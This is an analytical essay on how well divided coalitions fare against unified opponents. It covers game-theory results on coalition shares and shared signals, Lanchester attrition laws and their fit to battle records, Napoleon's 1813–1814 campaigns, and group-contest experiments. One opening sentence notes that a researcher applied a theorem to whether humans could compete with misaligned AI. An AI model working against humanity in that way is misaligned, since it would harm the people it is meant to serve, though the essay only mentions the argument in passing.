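If nine players face one, each of the nine can copy the opponent's strategy. Every player then gets 10% on average, and the nine get 90% in total without coordinating their moves. If eight players face a pair that acts as one, the eight have to form four pairs, each as well coordinated as the opposing pair, but the four pairs don't have to coordinate with one another. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later drew on this theorem in an argument about whether humans could compete successfully with misaligned AI.

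Taylor pointed out that copying a strategy may be hard in practice, because the right way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. She also noted that a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Spying would ruin the majority's plan in the first theorem, because an outsider who learned the secret number could choose it too. The second theorem is less vulnerable, because only players within the same group need to share a secret, and no group is larger than the opponent.

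Symmetry is a strong assumption too, because it means that each of the nine is as capable as the opponent and has the same options. The theorem also assumes a fixed total, so it does not cover a war in which one side can destroy much of what the sides are fighting over.

### Two players who beat three

Three out of five players are 60% of the players, but Taylor's second theorem guarantees them only 50%. They are more than half of the players but less than two-thirds, so the theorem applies with k = 2. Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, showed that this guarantee can't be improved. In the simplest version of his example, which a reader suggested, each of five players chooses red or blue. Everyone who chose the more common colour pays 1, and those who chose the other colour divide the money equally. If all five choose the same colour, nobody pays.

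Suppose two players team up and choose different colours. If the other three all choose blue, there are four blues and one red. The red player collects 4 and their partner pays 1, so the pair gains 3. If two of the three choose blue and one chooses red, there are three blues and two reds. Each red player collects 1.5, so the pair gains 0.5 and the three lose 0.5. Swapping red and blue gives the same results, so the three always lose at least 0.5, even if they can see the pair's choices before making their own.

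Adding 1 to each player's result and dividing by 5 turns this into a unit-sum game. The pair then gets 2.5/5, or half of the shares, and the three players get the other half. With more colours, even a coalition of nearly two-thirds of the players can be limited to half. If ten allied players each choose a different one of ten colours, nineteen opponents acting together can't get more than half of the shares.

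In the five-player game, two members of the three-player majority can copy the opposing pair by choosing different colours, but the third has no partner and loses. The two could profit by abandoning the third, since each pair would then gain 0.5 and the player left alone would lose 1. Not every majority has this problem. In a seven-player version, a coalition of four can split evenly between the colours and beat the other three.

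These examples do not weaken the guarantee for nine players against one. Nine out of ten is exactly (k − 1)/k with k = 10, so no players are left over.

### Coordinating without a shared signal

A coalition may get more than its proportional share if its members can coordinate. Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games*, compare two kinds of coalition against a single player. Members of a synchronous coalition can base their moves on a shared random signal, such as a coin toss that the opponent can't see. Members of an asynchronous coalition can agree on strategies beforehand, but each must randomize separately.

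In the game "odd man out", three players each choose one or two. If exactly two of them match, the third pays 1 to each of them. Two partners who share a secret coin toss can always match each other, and the third player fails to match them half the time and pays 2. The partners therefore gain 1 together on average. If they always choose the same number, the opponent can learn it and copy them. If they toss separate coins, they often fail to match each other, and their average gain is zero.

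In "odd man in", the two matching players each pay 1 to the third. The partners can agree that one of them will always choose "one" and the other will always choose "two". The opponent has to match one of them and loses 1 every time, even after learning the plan, so the partners would not gain more by using a shared coin to randomize their choices.

| Game | Partners' average gain with a shared signal | Average gain without one |
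|---|---|---|
| Odd man out, two options | 1 | 0 |
| Odd man in, two options | 1 | 1 |
| Odd man out, three options | 1.33 | 0 |
| Odd man in, three options | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Buck and colleagues also study a three-player version of Guts, a poker game in which everyone decides at the same time whether to hold or drop their hand. Two partners can profit, but only if they share a signal. *Continuous guts poker and numerical optimization of generalized recursive games* (2022) had left open whether they could profit.

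Buck and colleagues generated random symmetric games for three players to see what is typical. Without a shared signal, the partners kept on average 53% of the possible gain when each player had four options and 63% when each had six. In many games, though, the partners kept either everything or nothing. Buck and colleagues caution that they had only 300 samples, and random games may not resemble real conflicts.

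In all of these symmetric games, partners can at least break even by playing independently, so without a signal they lose only the extra gain from working together. In other games they can lose far more. *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2017) gives an example in which every member of two teams chooses heads or tails. A unanimous team beats a divided one. If both teams are unanimous, one wins when their choices match and the other wins when they differ. If neither is unanimous, they draw.

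A team of nine with a secret shared coin would break even in this game. Without a shared signal, the best the nine can do is toss separate coins, and the other team can then win 511 times out of 512 by always choosing heads. Schulman and Vazirani prove that, in any game with two options per player, a team of nine that would break even with a shared signal can do at least this well without one.

*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) measures the loss as a ratio for a team facing a single adversary. For example, nine people might catch a fugitive only if they all search the right one of two houses. They succeed half the time if one shared coin flip decides where they all search, but their chance falls to 1/512, or 1/256 of what it was, if each person flips a separate coin. This is the worst possible ratio for nine people with two options each.

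Communication during the game can help a team even more than a signal beforehand. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) shows that adding a spy who sees the adversary's moves improves the team's result if the members can communicate while they play, but makes no difference if they can only agree on a joint plan in advance.

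## Attrition equations and the cost of fighting separately

The models so far mostly concern how much each ally contributes. In a war it also matters whether the contributions arrive together. Military analysts use attrition equations, which describe how opposing forces wear each other down, to calculate how much fighting separately weakens allies. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and a Russian, M. Osipov, each wrote early versions.

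### The square law

Suppose a red force has R soldiers left and a green force has G. In Lanchester's aimed-fire model, every soldier can see the enemy, and moves on to a new target when the old one falls. If each green soldier kills g reds per hour and each red soldier kills r greens, then

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives

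rR² − gG² = constant.

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so only green can run out of soldiers and red must win. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls rR² and gG² the fighting strengths of the two sides. A side's strength is proportional to its soldiers' effectiveness and to the square of their number, which is why the result is called the square law. Doubling the number of soldiers doubles the shots they fire and halves the enemy fire each one receives.

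The larger force therefore wins with few losses. If 900 soldiers fight 350 of equal quality, about 829 of the larger force survive (√(900² − 350²)). The larger side loses about 71 soldiers and kills 350.

### The linear law

In other kinds of combat, strength is only proportional to numbers. Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, describes two of them. Ancient battles consisted largely of one-on-one duels, so extra soldiers had to wait their turn. Losses on both sides are then constant while the battle lasts. In the second kind, both sides fire blindly into an area, as artillery often does. The number of hits depends on how many soldiers are firing and how many targets the area contains, so

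dR/dt = −gRG and dG/dt = −rRG.

In both cases, dR/dG = g/r, and the constant quantity is rR − gG. If 350 soldiers fight 900 of equal quality under this linear law, they kill 350 before they all die, and 550 of their enemies survive.

Even with aimed fire, a large force may be unable to use its full numbers. MacKay considers a small, technologically superior force in a "target-rich environment", where its soldiers find targets easily but the larger side can't use all its weapons. In his equations for this case, the smaller side's losses do not depend on the size of the larger side. Suppose 100 greens, each 30 times as effective as a red, face 900 reds. Under the square law, the greens would lose. In MacKay's version, the greens cut the reds to 170 by the time they are down to 50. Even if the square law applies from then on, the greens win with about 39 survivors.

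Atkinson, Kress and MacKay study forces that cannot deploy all their soldiers. They find that a side that faces aimed fire and can deploy at most half its force gains more from deploying more of its existing units than from extra reserves or an equal increase in effectiveness. A coalition with many idle soldiers should therefore try to get them into the fight before it recruits more.

### Fighting the parts in turn

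Now suppose a unified force of U soldiers meets N enemies of equal quality, who have split into k equal parts. It fights one part at a time, and each part fights to the end without help. Under the square law, each battle reduces the square of the unified force's size by (N/k)². After all k battles, its remaining size squared is

U² − k(N/k)² = U² − N²/k.

The unified force therefore wins if U is greater than N/√k. Under the linear law, it loses N/k soldiers in each battle, so it still needs more than N soldiers to win. The following table shows how many soldiers it needs to match an enemy with 900.

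| How the 900 enemies fight | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 900 | 900 |
| In 2 equal parts, one after the other | 636 | 900 |
| In 3 equal parts | 520 | 900 |
| In 9 equal parts | 300 | 900 |
| In 100 equal parts | 90 | 900 |

Under the square law, nine armies of 100 that fight one at a time are only as strong as 300 soldiers fighting together. That is a third of their 900 soldiers, but only a ninth of the fighting strength they would have if they all fought at once. An opposing army of 350 would lose to all 900 at once, but would beat the nine armies in turn and have 180 survivors.

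In MacKay's example, 200 reds fight 100 greens, and each green is three times as effective as a red. With r = 1 and g = 3, red's fighting strength is 200² = 40,000 and green's is 3 × 100² = 30,000. Red wins with 100 survivors.

If green can fight two groups of 100 reds in turn, each group has a strength of 10,000. The first battle reduces green's strength from 30,000 to 20,000, which corresponds to 82 soldiers. The second reduces it to 10,000, so green destroys the whole red force and keeps about 58 of its original 100 soldiers. Under the linear law, green would win with 33 survivors whether or not the reds were divided, since 3 × 100 is more than 200.

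Better quality can also make up for being outnumbered nine to one. For 100 soldiers to match nine armies of 100 at once, each must be 81 times as effective as an enemy soldier. If they can fight the armies one at a time, nine times as effective is enough. Under the linear law, they must be nine times as effective in both cases.

If the parts have sizes N₁, N₂ and so on, equal or not, the unified force needs √(N₁² + N₂² + …) soldiers to beat them in turn under the square law. One army of 500 and eight of 50 have the same total as nine armies of 100, but beating them in turn takes 520 soldiers, compared with 300 for the nine equal armies. A coalition with one dominant member therefore loses less by fighting separately than one with equal members.

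Fighting in different places does no harm by itself. MacKay points out that if both sides split in half and fight two identical battles at the same time, the result is the same as in one large battle. A divided side suffers when the enemy's whole force can fight one part while the other parts do nothing. The enemy must reach each part before help arrives, which depends on distances and warning times. Replacing losses can matter even more than the order of the battles. A force of 110 that could replace its losses after every battle would beat any number of armies of 100 in turn. Armies that could rebuild or retreat towards their allies would do better than the table suggests.

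The reassuring figures in the linear law's column also depend on the assumption that each part spreads out over as much ground as the whole would have. This matters because, as MacKay notes, a side's strength under area fire is inversely proportional to the area over which its enemy is spread. If each of the nine armies instead occupies only a ninth of that ground, the enemy's shells hit targets nine times as often, and the enemy needs only 100 soldiers to match all nine in turn.

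Deitchman's model of guerrilla war, which Kress also describes, combines the two laws. Hidden guerrillas aim at an exposed regular army, which can only fire blindly into the area where they are hiding. If the size of that area stays the same, fighting in separate groups weakens the regular army but not the guerrillas. If 90 guerrillas can just match the whole army, 10 can match it when it fights in nine equal parts, partly because 10 guerrillas are harder to hit than 90. Division therefore need not weaken a coalition whose members are hard to find.

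### One force against several that fire together

If the allies all fire at the same time, the unified force must choose its targets. In 2014, Kyle Lin and Niall MacKay worked out the best policy under aimed fire. As Kress explains, the force should concentrate on one type of enemy at a time. It should target the types in descending order of the product of two rates: how fast one of the force's soldiers kills that type, and how fast one soldier of that type kills the force's soldiers. This product measures how quickly a given amount of fire reduces the incoming damage.

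Suppose the force faces 100 infantry and 100 gunners, all equally easy to kill. Each infantryman is as effective as one of the force's own soldiers, and each gunner is four times as effective.

| Order of fire | Soldiers needed to match both groups |
|---|---|
| Gunners first | 265 |
| At random | 316 |
| Infantry first | 361 |

If the gunners dig in and become five times harder to kill, their product falls from 4 to 0.8, while the infantry's stays at 1. The infantry should then be the first target, even though the gunners are still more dangerous.

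*Lanchester models for mixed forces with semi-dynamical target allocation* (2009) had already proved that destroying enemy types in succession is best within a restricted class of policies. The 2014 proof covers policies that can change in any way during the battle. MacKay (2018), in *Lanchester models of mixed & multilateral fights*, explains that any departure from the best order causes a loss the force cannot later recover. But if both sides have several types and some are especially good against others, firing at one type at a time is not generally best. *Optimization in a non-linear Lanchester-type model involving supply units* (2020) extends the one-against-many problem to enemies with supply units, where the best policy is again to direct all fire at whichever force has the highest "threatening rate".

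For a coalition of identical armies, all the products are equal, so the order in which the enemy attacks them makes no difference. Nine armies of 100 that all fire at once count as 900 soldiers, whether their enemy spreads its fire or destroys them one by one. The enemy therefore threatens them much less by concentrating its fire than by keeping most of them out of the battle.

### When the allies also shoot at each other

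Kress, Caulkins and colleagues (2017), in *Lanchester Model for Three-Way Combat*, study three forces that fight one another with aimed fire. Each force divides its fire between the other two in fixed proportions, and coalitions are not possible. When one force is gone, the other two fight on under the square law. There is no simple formula for the winner in general, but a symmetric case shows how much fighting between two of the forces can help the third.

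Suppose two armies of 100 soldiers each aim 90% of their fire at each other and 10% at a third force of 20, which splits its fire evenly between them. Every soldier kills one enemy per unit of time. At the start, each large army loses 100 soldiers per unit of time, 90 to its rival and 10 to the third force, while the third force loses 20, 10 to each army. All three shrink at the same proportional rate, so they destroy one another. Any third force larger than 20 wins, and one of 30 ends with about 13 survivors. If the two armies had aimed only at the third force, it would have needed more than 200 soldiers to win.

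In this symmetric case, the usable share of the two armies equals the share of their fire that they aim at the common enemy. This also holds for more than two armies if everyone spreads their fire evenly. Nine armies of 100 that aim two-thirds of their fire at one another are as effective as 300 soldiers, the same as nine armies that fight the enemy one at a time.

A third force too weak to win may still be a "king maker" that decides which of the other two wins by choosing whom to shoot at. Kress and colleagues also find that the third force can benefit when one of its rivals becomes deadlier to the other. In one example, raising the first force's kill rate against the second from 1 to 100 improves the third's chances almost as much as the first's. All of these results depend on each force dividing its fire in fixed proportions, but two armies that noticed a third gaining on them would have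 good reason to stop shooting at each other.

### When everyone can change targets

Kress, Lin and MacKay (2018), in *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War*, model a war in which any number of forces can continuously redirect their fire. Each force tries to maximise its own survivors minus the total number of enemy survivors. A force that can win therefore tries to keep as many soldiers as possible, while one that can't tries to leave the winner with as few as possible.

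With this objective, a force wins if it can beat all the others even when they combine against it. If no force can do this, all of them are destroyed. When all soldiers are equally effective, a force wins only if it has more soldiers than all its rivals put together. For example, a force of 55 can beat rivals of 25 and 20 and will have about 32 survivors.

Forces of 40, 35 and 25 would destroy one another. For example, the first and second could each aim 25 soldiers' worth of fire at the other, the first and third 15, and the second and third 10. Each force then receives fire in proportion to its size, so their relative sizes never change. If one of them came close to outweighing the other two combined, those two would turn more of their fire on it. In the balance-of-power model of Niou and Ordeshook, three states with strengths of 40, 35 and 25 all survived, because they could buy off an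 attack by giving up resources.

Kress and colleagues doubt that two of three opposing forces would ally to eliminate the third before fighting each other. The third could divide its fire so that its two enemies were exactly equal when it was destroyed, and they would then destroy each other. In practice it could not divide its fire that precisely, so one of the two would gain an advantage. Since neither can be sure that it would be the one to gain it, both have reason to keep the third force alive as a counterweight.

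The result holds for any objective that rises with a force's own survivors and falls with those of its enemies, and a version holds for duels under the linear law. It changes if each force cares only about its own losses and tries to reduce them as fast as possible. In a three-way fight with this objective, the two most effective forces tend to fight each other and leave the weakest alone. Something similar happens in a "truel", a duel between three people. MacKay gives an example in which the players hit with probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, a random player shoots each time, and everyone aims at their most accurate opponent. The best shot survives 30% of the time, the second best 33% and the worst 37%.

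In the multilateral model, coalition members don't need a treaty to concentrate their fire on a strong enemy that is about to dominate them, because each does so out of self-interest. If they succeed, they avoid being defeated one at a time, but they and the enemy still destroy one another. This mutual destruction depends on both the objective and the lack of any way to stop fighting. Kress and colleagues applied the model to the war in Syria and named two ways out: a political agreement, or an outside power strong enough to make one side dominant.

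### Several battles at once

Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields*, remove the unified force's ability to move soldiers between battlefields once combat begins, even from a battle it has already won. The force knows how many enemies are on each battlefield and divides its soldiers among the battlefields beforehand. Kress describes a real situation of this kind, in which government troops attack insurgent strongholds too far apart to reinforce one another.

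Under the square law, a unified force needs at least Gᵢ√(gᵢ/rᵢ) soldiers to destroy Gᵢ enemies on battlefield i, where gᵢ is the effectiveness of the enemy's soldiers and rᵢ is that of its own. With equal quality, it needs Gᵢ. Destroying nine armies of 100 therefore takes 900 soldiers if the force must divide among nine battlefields, the same number as if the nine armies fought together. A force that can move from one army to the next needs only 300. Even a force large enough to win both ways loses many more soldiers if it can't move. If 1,000 soldiers divide evenly among the nine battlefields, 436 survive. If they stay together and fight the nine armies in turn, 954 survive.

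With fewer soldiers, the best allocation depends on the objective. For 350 soldiers facing the same nine armies, Slavík and Švígler's rules give the following results.

| Objective | Best allocation | Enemies killed | Own losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill as many enemies as possible | 100 to each of three battlefields, 50 to a fourth | 313 | 350 |
| Win as many battles as possible | 100 to each of three battlefields, 50 in reserve | 300 | 300 |
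| Keep as many of its own soldiers as possible | All 350 to one battlefield | 100 | 15 |
| Kill as many enemies as possible per soldier lost | All 350 to one battlefield | 100 | 15 |

They also consider a force that wants to keep as many soldiers as possible while destroying every enemy. It should send soldiers to each battlefield in proportion to the minimum needed there, which is why the 1,000 soldiers above are divided evenly.

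The attack that kills the most enemies can even leave every enemy army undefeated. If 100 soldiers face armies of 105 and 60, they kill the most by all attacking the larger army, killing 73 before they die. Sending 60 to destroy the smaller army and 40 against the larger one would kill only 68.

When the enemy armies differ in size, finding the allocation that kills the most enemy soldiers is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The unified force has to find the set of enemy armies against which its soldiers are best used, and the number of possible sets doubles with each additional army. Slavík and Švígler give an exact method that is practical when army sizes are whole numbers and not too large.

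In their model, the unified force knows exactly where its enemies are, and the enemies cannot respond. In Lin and MacKay's model, the enemies can't choose their targets either, but they all fire at the unified force from the start, and it can redirect its fire at any moment. Every side can choose its targets only in the multilateral model. Defeat in detail requires that the unified force can bring its survivors from one battle to the next while the remaining enemies wait, and none of these models includes that condition.

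## What battle records and campaigns show about concentration

How much a coalition loses by fighting in separate parts depends on which attrition law real battles follow. Under the square law, 300 soldiers can match nine armies of 100 fought one at a time, while under the linear law it takes 900. Analysts have tried to determine which law is more accurate by fitting the equations to daily records of troops and losses. Such records exist for few battles, and most of the work concerns three from the Second World War.

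Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, used a formula that covers several laws at once. If red has R soldiers and green has G, then

red's daily losses = g × G^α × R^β,

and green's losses follow the same formula with the sides swapped. The square law has α = 1 and β = 0, and the linear law has both equal to 1. With α = 0 and β = 1, a side's losses depend only on its own size, as they might if disease killed more soldiers than the enemy did. Analysts call this the logarithmic law. By the same derivation as for the square law, a side's fighting strength depends on its numbers raised to the power α − β + 1. This strength exponent is 2 under the square law, 1 under the linear law and 0 under the logarithmic law. The higher it is, the more a side suffers from fighting in separate parts.

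### Iwo Jima

*A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) reports the best-known success for the square law. Engel used daily American figures from Iwo Jima, where 73,000 Americans landed in early 1945 to take an island held by 21,500 Japanese. He estimated that each Japanese soldier caused 0.054 American casualties a day and each American caused 0.011 Japanese casualties, and his curve followed the American numbers closely.

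Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for. Engel's version has an R² of 0.994. The best exponents Stymfal found were α = 1.05 and β = 0, almost exactly the square law. But the linear law also reaches 0.90 and the logarithmic law 0.94, and a wide range of other exponents exceed 0.99. Stymfal attributes this to the lack of daily figures for the Japanese. A model only has to start with 21,500 Japanese troops and end with almost none, so the numbers in between can be whatever makes the model fit.

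The measure is also easy to score well on, because it compares the predicted number of American troops with the actual number, and both jump when reinforcements land and decline slowly afterwards. A model in which the Americans lose 580 soldiers every day, regardless of how many troops either side has, scores about 0.91, slightly better than the linear law.

### The Ardennes and Kursk

Records from the Ardennes (December 1944 to January 1945) and Kursk (July 1943) cover both sides, so they allow a harder test. Bracken combined soldiers, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into one measure of strength, used ten days of the Ardennes campaign, and found that the linear law fitted best. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fits.

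*Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) uses 15 days of data from the southern part of the battle. The records show which units were fighting each day, and the equations fit much better when only those units are counted. The table gives the exponents from these studies. Bracken and Fricker's measures of fit can't be compared between battles, so their rows have no R². The R² for Iwo Jima is for troop numbers, while those for Kursk are for daily casualties, which are much harder to predict.

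| Data and method | α (enemy's numbers) | β (own numbers) | Strength exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, best fit (Stymfal) | 1.05 | 0 | 2.05 | 0.99 |
| Ardennes, ten days (Bracken) | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Ardennes, whole campaign (Fricker) | 0 | 3 | −2 | – |
| Kursk, search over a grid of exponents (Dinges) | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| Kursk, regression on logarithms (Dinges) | 0.57 | 1.69 | −0.1 | 0.55 |
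| Kursk, linear law imposed (Dinges) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Kursk, logarithmic law imposed (Dinges) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Kursk, square law imposed (Dinges) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.29 |

The linear law fits the Kursk data best, but the two methods that did not fix the exponents in advance disagree: one implies that concentration matters even more than under the square law, and the other that it does not matter at all. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester equations to the battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that many combinations of exponents fit both battles about equally well, and that none of the three basic laws fits well or consistently beats the others.

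Dividing a battle into phases improves the fit, but this can be misleading. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports that R² at Kursk rose to about 0.8 for all three laws when researchers fitted four phases separately. Predicting the average loss in each phase also gave 0.8, so troop numbers added almost nothing to what the phases explained. *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models* (Hartley and Helmbold, 1995) found that a single square law with constant coefficients does not fit the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War.

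Pincombe and colleagues also found that the Soviets tended to suffer a larger share of the losses when they had more troops fighting relative to the Germans, the opposite of what the square law predicts. One possible reason is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavy losses, although Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern. They also found that the amount of German small-arms fire was unrelated to the number of German soldiers fighting. If more soldiers do not produce more fire, the basic assumption behind both of Lanchester's laws fails.

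Records of whole battles show a similar pattern. In 1977, Janice Fain analysed 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, in a paper that The Dupuy Institute has reprinted. On her fitted line, a force twice the size of its enemy suffers about 1.5 times as many casualties. Under the square law it would suffer half as many, and under the linear law the same number. Her line explained only about 7% of the variation, but an earlier study of battles from 1618 to 1905 had found much the same pattern.

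The evidence therefore favours neither law. The square law fits well only at Iwo Jima, where the test is weakest. It implies that a coalition fighting in nine separate parts loses two-thirds of its strength, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that this always happens. These studies can't rule out a large loss either, because they mostly examine how losses vary from day to day within a battle and don't compare armies that fought together with armies that fought separately.

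### When a larger force can use its numbers

A force can outnumber its enemy overall and still be outnumbered where the fighting is. At Kursk, according to Dinges's tables, the Soviets had an average of 450,000 combat troops on the southern front from 5 to 18 July, and the Germans had 299,000. But only 148,000 of the Soviet troops were in units that were fighting, compared with 218,000 of the Germans. The Soviets had a single command and were holding back reserves, so poor coordination did not cause this. Even when two-thirds of a coalition's troops are idle, disunity may not be the reason.

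In *Fight the power*, Johnson and MacKay (2015) compare two attacks led by the Sioux leader Crazy Horse. In 1866, 2,000 Sioux surrounded 81 American cavalrymen and killed them all. The next year, about 1,000 Sioux attacked some 30 soldiers and civilians behind a ring of wagons. The attackers came up a narrow ravine where only the men in front could shoot, and withdrew after several hours. The defenders also had new, faster-loading rifles, so the terrain was not the only difference.

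Johnson and MacKay argue that raids in which many attackers surprise a few victims come close to following the square law, both among early humans and chimpanzees. If the two sides are equally skilled and fight to the finish, attackers who outnumber their victims three to one each have a one in three chance of dying under the linear law, but only about a one in 18 chance under the square law. They suggest that humans evolved to judge the strength of a group accordingly, though this is a hypothesis about psychology and not a test of the law. They accept that battle outcomes provide little evidence for the square law, since the weaker side can usually find a way to stop its enemy from ganging up on it. Concentration therefore helps most when the victims have no time to run, find cover or call for help.

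### Interior lines: February 1814

A unified force's position often lets it concentrate its strength against one part of a divided enemy. A force has interior lines if it stands between the parts of its enemy and can move from one to another faster than they can join up. Travel time matters more than distance, so a force can gain interior lines from a good road or a captured bridge and lose them when a road turns muddy.

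Napoleon's Six Days' Campaign is a famous example of concentration against a divided enemy. In early 1814, Russia, Prussia, Austria and their allies invaded France with two main armies. The larger, under the Austrian Karl von Schwarzenberg, advanced slowly along the Seine. Further north, the Prussian general Gebhard von Blücher hurried towards Paris with about 55,000 Russians and Prussians, who were spread out along the roads south of the Marne. Napoleon left part of his army to watch Schwarzenberg and marched north with about 30,000 men.

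On 10 February Napoleon reached the middle of Blücher's line at Champaubert and destroyed a Russian corps of about 4,000. This put him between Blücher to the east and the two corps that had gone ahead to the west. He left a small force to watch Blücher and turned west. The next day he beat Fabian von Osten-Sacken's Russian corps at Montmirail. Ludwig Yorck, who commanded the nearby Prussian corps and had advised Sacken to retreat, arrived late with only part of his troops. Napoleon chased both corps over the Marne at Château-Thierry on 12 February. He then marched back east and beat Blücher's own force of about 20,000 at Vauchamps on 14 February. The four battlefields lie within 40 km of one another.

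Suppose the four parts of Blücher's army had 4,000, 15,000, 16,000 and 20,000 men. Under the square law with equal quality, a force that fights them in turn needs

√(4,000² + 15,000² + 16,000² + 20,000²) ≈ 30,000

men to match them, which is about what Napoleon had. Under the linear law he would have needed 55,000. But the square law also implies that the fighting would have used up his whole army, and he lost only about 4,000 men while his enemies lost more than 17,000. Many of the allied losses were prisoners, and columns retreated or broke long before they had fought to the end. The calculation gives a rough idea of the advantage Napoleon gained from fighting the parts separately, but leaves out much of how he won.

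Napoleon lost the campaign despite these victories. Reinforcements brought Blücher's army back to around 50,000 men within about ten days, while Napoleon could not easily replace his losses. In March he attacked Blücher again at Laon, where the allies had about twice as many men, and lost. When he moved east to threaten their supply lines, the allies ignored him and marched on Paris. The city surrendered on 31 March, and Napoleon abdicated in April.

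### A simple rule: autumn 1813

A few months earlier, most of the same allies had faced the same danger in Germany and avoided it. On 12 July 1813, during an armistice, the rulers of Russia and Prussia and the Crown Prince of Sweden agreed on a strategy at Trachenberg in Silesia. The Austrians amended it and joined the war in August. The allies then had three main armies: about 230,000 men under Schwarzenberg in Bohemia, 100,000 under Blücher in Silesia, and 120,000 near Berlin under the Swedish crown prince, Jean Bernadotte, a former marshal of Napoleon's. Napoleon had about 400,000 men in Germany, including garrisons. From his base at Dresden, between the allied armies, he could march against any of the three.

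The core of the Trachenberg Plan was that each army would retreat if Napoleon himself advanced against it, but would attack the marshals he had left behind and threaten his supply lines if he was elsewhere.

A commander only had to know whether Napoleon was in front of him to follow this rule, not what the other two were doing. Messages between the commanders had to travel around Napoleon's position, which could take days. A plan for all three to attack on the same morning would have failed if one of them was late.

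A simple example shows how this can work under the square law. Suppose a unified force of 350 faces three allied armies of 150 each. If the armies stand and fight one at a time, the unified force beats all three and has about 235 survivors. But suppose it has to leave 100 soldiers facing each of two armies to protect its bases, and chases the third with the remaining 150. The third army retreats, while the other two each beat the 100 soldiers in front of them and keep about 112. The allies then have about 374 soldiers against 150. By refusing battle, they have divided their enemy and can defeat it one part at a time.

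The real campaign went much the same way. Napoleon marched against Blücher in August, and Blücher retreated. When Napoleon turned back to protect Dresden, he left Marshal Macdonald behind, and Blücher attacked and beat Macdonald at the Katzbach on 26 August. Bernadotte's army beat Marshal Oudinot at Großbeeren on 23 August and Marshal Ney at Dennewitz on 6 September. Between those two battles, Schwarzenberg's army and a Prussian corps trapped General Vandamme at Kulm. Napoleon's subordinates lost around 50,000 men in about two weeks.

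The exception was Dresden, which Schwarzenberg attacked on 26 August. He stayed to fight after Napoleon arrived and lost up to 38,000 men, while the French lost about 10,000. The allies then went back to avoiding Napoleon until October, when all their armies closed in on him at Leipzig. By 18 October they had more than 300,000 men there and he had fewer than 200,000. His central position had become a disadvantage because he could no longer beat one army before the others arrived.

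The rule reduced the need for coordination but did not remove it. The allies still had to bring their armies together for the final battle, and each had to trust the others to attack in their turn. Retreating from Napoleon is in a commander's own interest, but attacking his marshals loses men and mostly benefits the other armies. Bernadotte's Prussian subordinates suspected him of free-riding, and they did most of the fighting at Großbeeren and Dennewitz. The allies also needed room to retreat and an enemy with something to protect. If Napoleon had not had to hold Dresden and his supply lines, he could have kept his army together and continued to chase one of the allied armies.

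### What famous campaigns leave out

These two campaigns show that a smaller unified force can beat a divided one part by part, and that a coalition can prevent this without a tight common command. They can't show how often either happens. Military writers remember Napoleon's six days in February because he achieved so much with a small force, and they write less about commanders who tried to get between two enemies and arrived too late. Napoleon himself failed to keep two enemies apart at Waterloo in June 1815. He had beaten Blücher two days earlier and sent part of his army to keep him away, but Blücher still arrived in time to help the British and their allies win.

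Both campaigns also involve the same general, whose skill the allies feared so much that they built their plan around it. A less able commander with the same interior lines might have achieved much less. The allies of 1813 also had more men, and Napoleon had lost most of an army in Russia the year before. They might have won with a different plan, though Dresden suggests that their losses would have been heavier.

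Estimating how often separated allies are defeated in detail would require a list of every occasion when a unified force stood between them, including those that led to no battle. Databases of battles leave out moves such as Blücher's retreats in 1813, just as lists of wars leave out those that alliances deterred.

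## Laboratory experiments on group contests and alliances

Experimenters can compare how a side performs when it is united and when it is divided, at least for people competing over small sums of money. Historians can't rerun the campaign of February 1814 with Blücher's army in one place to see how much its separation weakened it.

### A typical experiment

Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, used a standard design. He recruited 108 students at Purdue University and put them into groups of three, each competing against one other group. In each round, every student received 60 tokens, worth $1.20, and privately chose how many to contribute to the group, keeping the rest. A computer then drew the winning group by lottery. A group that contributed X tokens against the other's Y won with probability X / (X + Y), so 45 tokens against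 15 gave a 75% chance of winning. Every member of the winning group got a prize, and nobody got their contributions back.

After each round, the students learned how much effort each group had made and which had won. The computer then shuffled them into new groups so nobody could build a reputation. Each student played 60 rounds, ten of which counted for payment, and earned $21 on average.

### Effort and group size

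Participants in almost every experiment in Sheremeta's review put in more effort than theory predicts. In experiments by Abbink and colleagues (2010) and Ahn and colleagues (2011), groups of four competed with one another and spent up to five times the predicted amount. If victory is worth 100 to each member, such a group should spend 25 in total, which one member could provide alone. Single players also overspend, by a median of 72% across 30 experiments, so some of the excess is unrelated to playing in groups, but groups exceed the prediction by much more.

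If both groups had commanders who counted all four members' gains, each group would also spend four times the predicted amount. A group that overspends fourfold therefore spends as much as a perfectly calculating unified side would, although nobody directs its members.

These experiments give little support to the group-size paradox. In one by Kugler and colleagues (2010), three people competed with five for a prize of 150 that the winners split equally. Theory predicts 7.8 units of effort from each of the three and 2.8 from each of the five, which would give the smaller group a 63% chance of winning, but the larger group was more likely to win. Abbink and Ahn set one person against four. Theory predicts even odds in that contest, but the larger side was again more likely to win.

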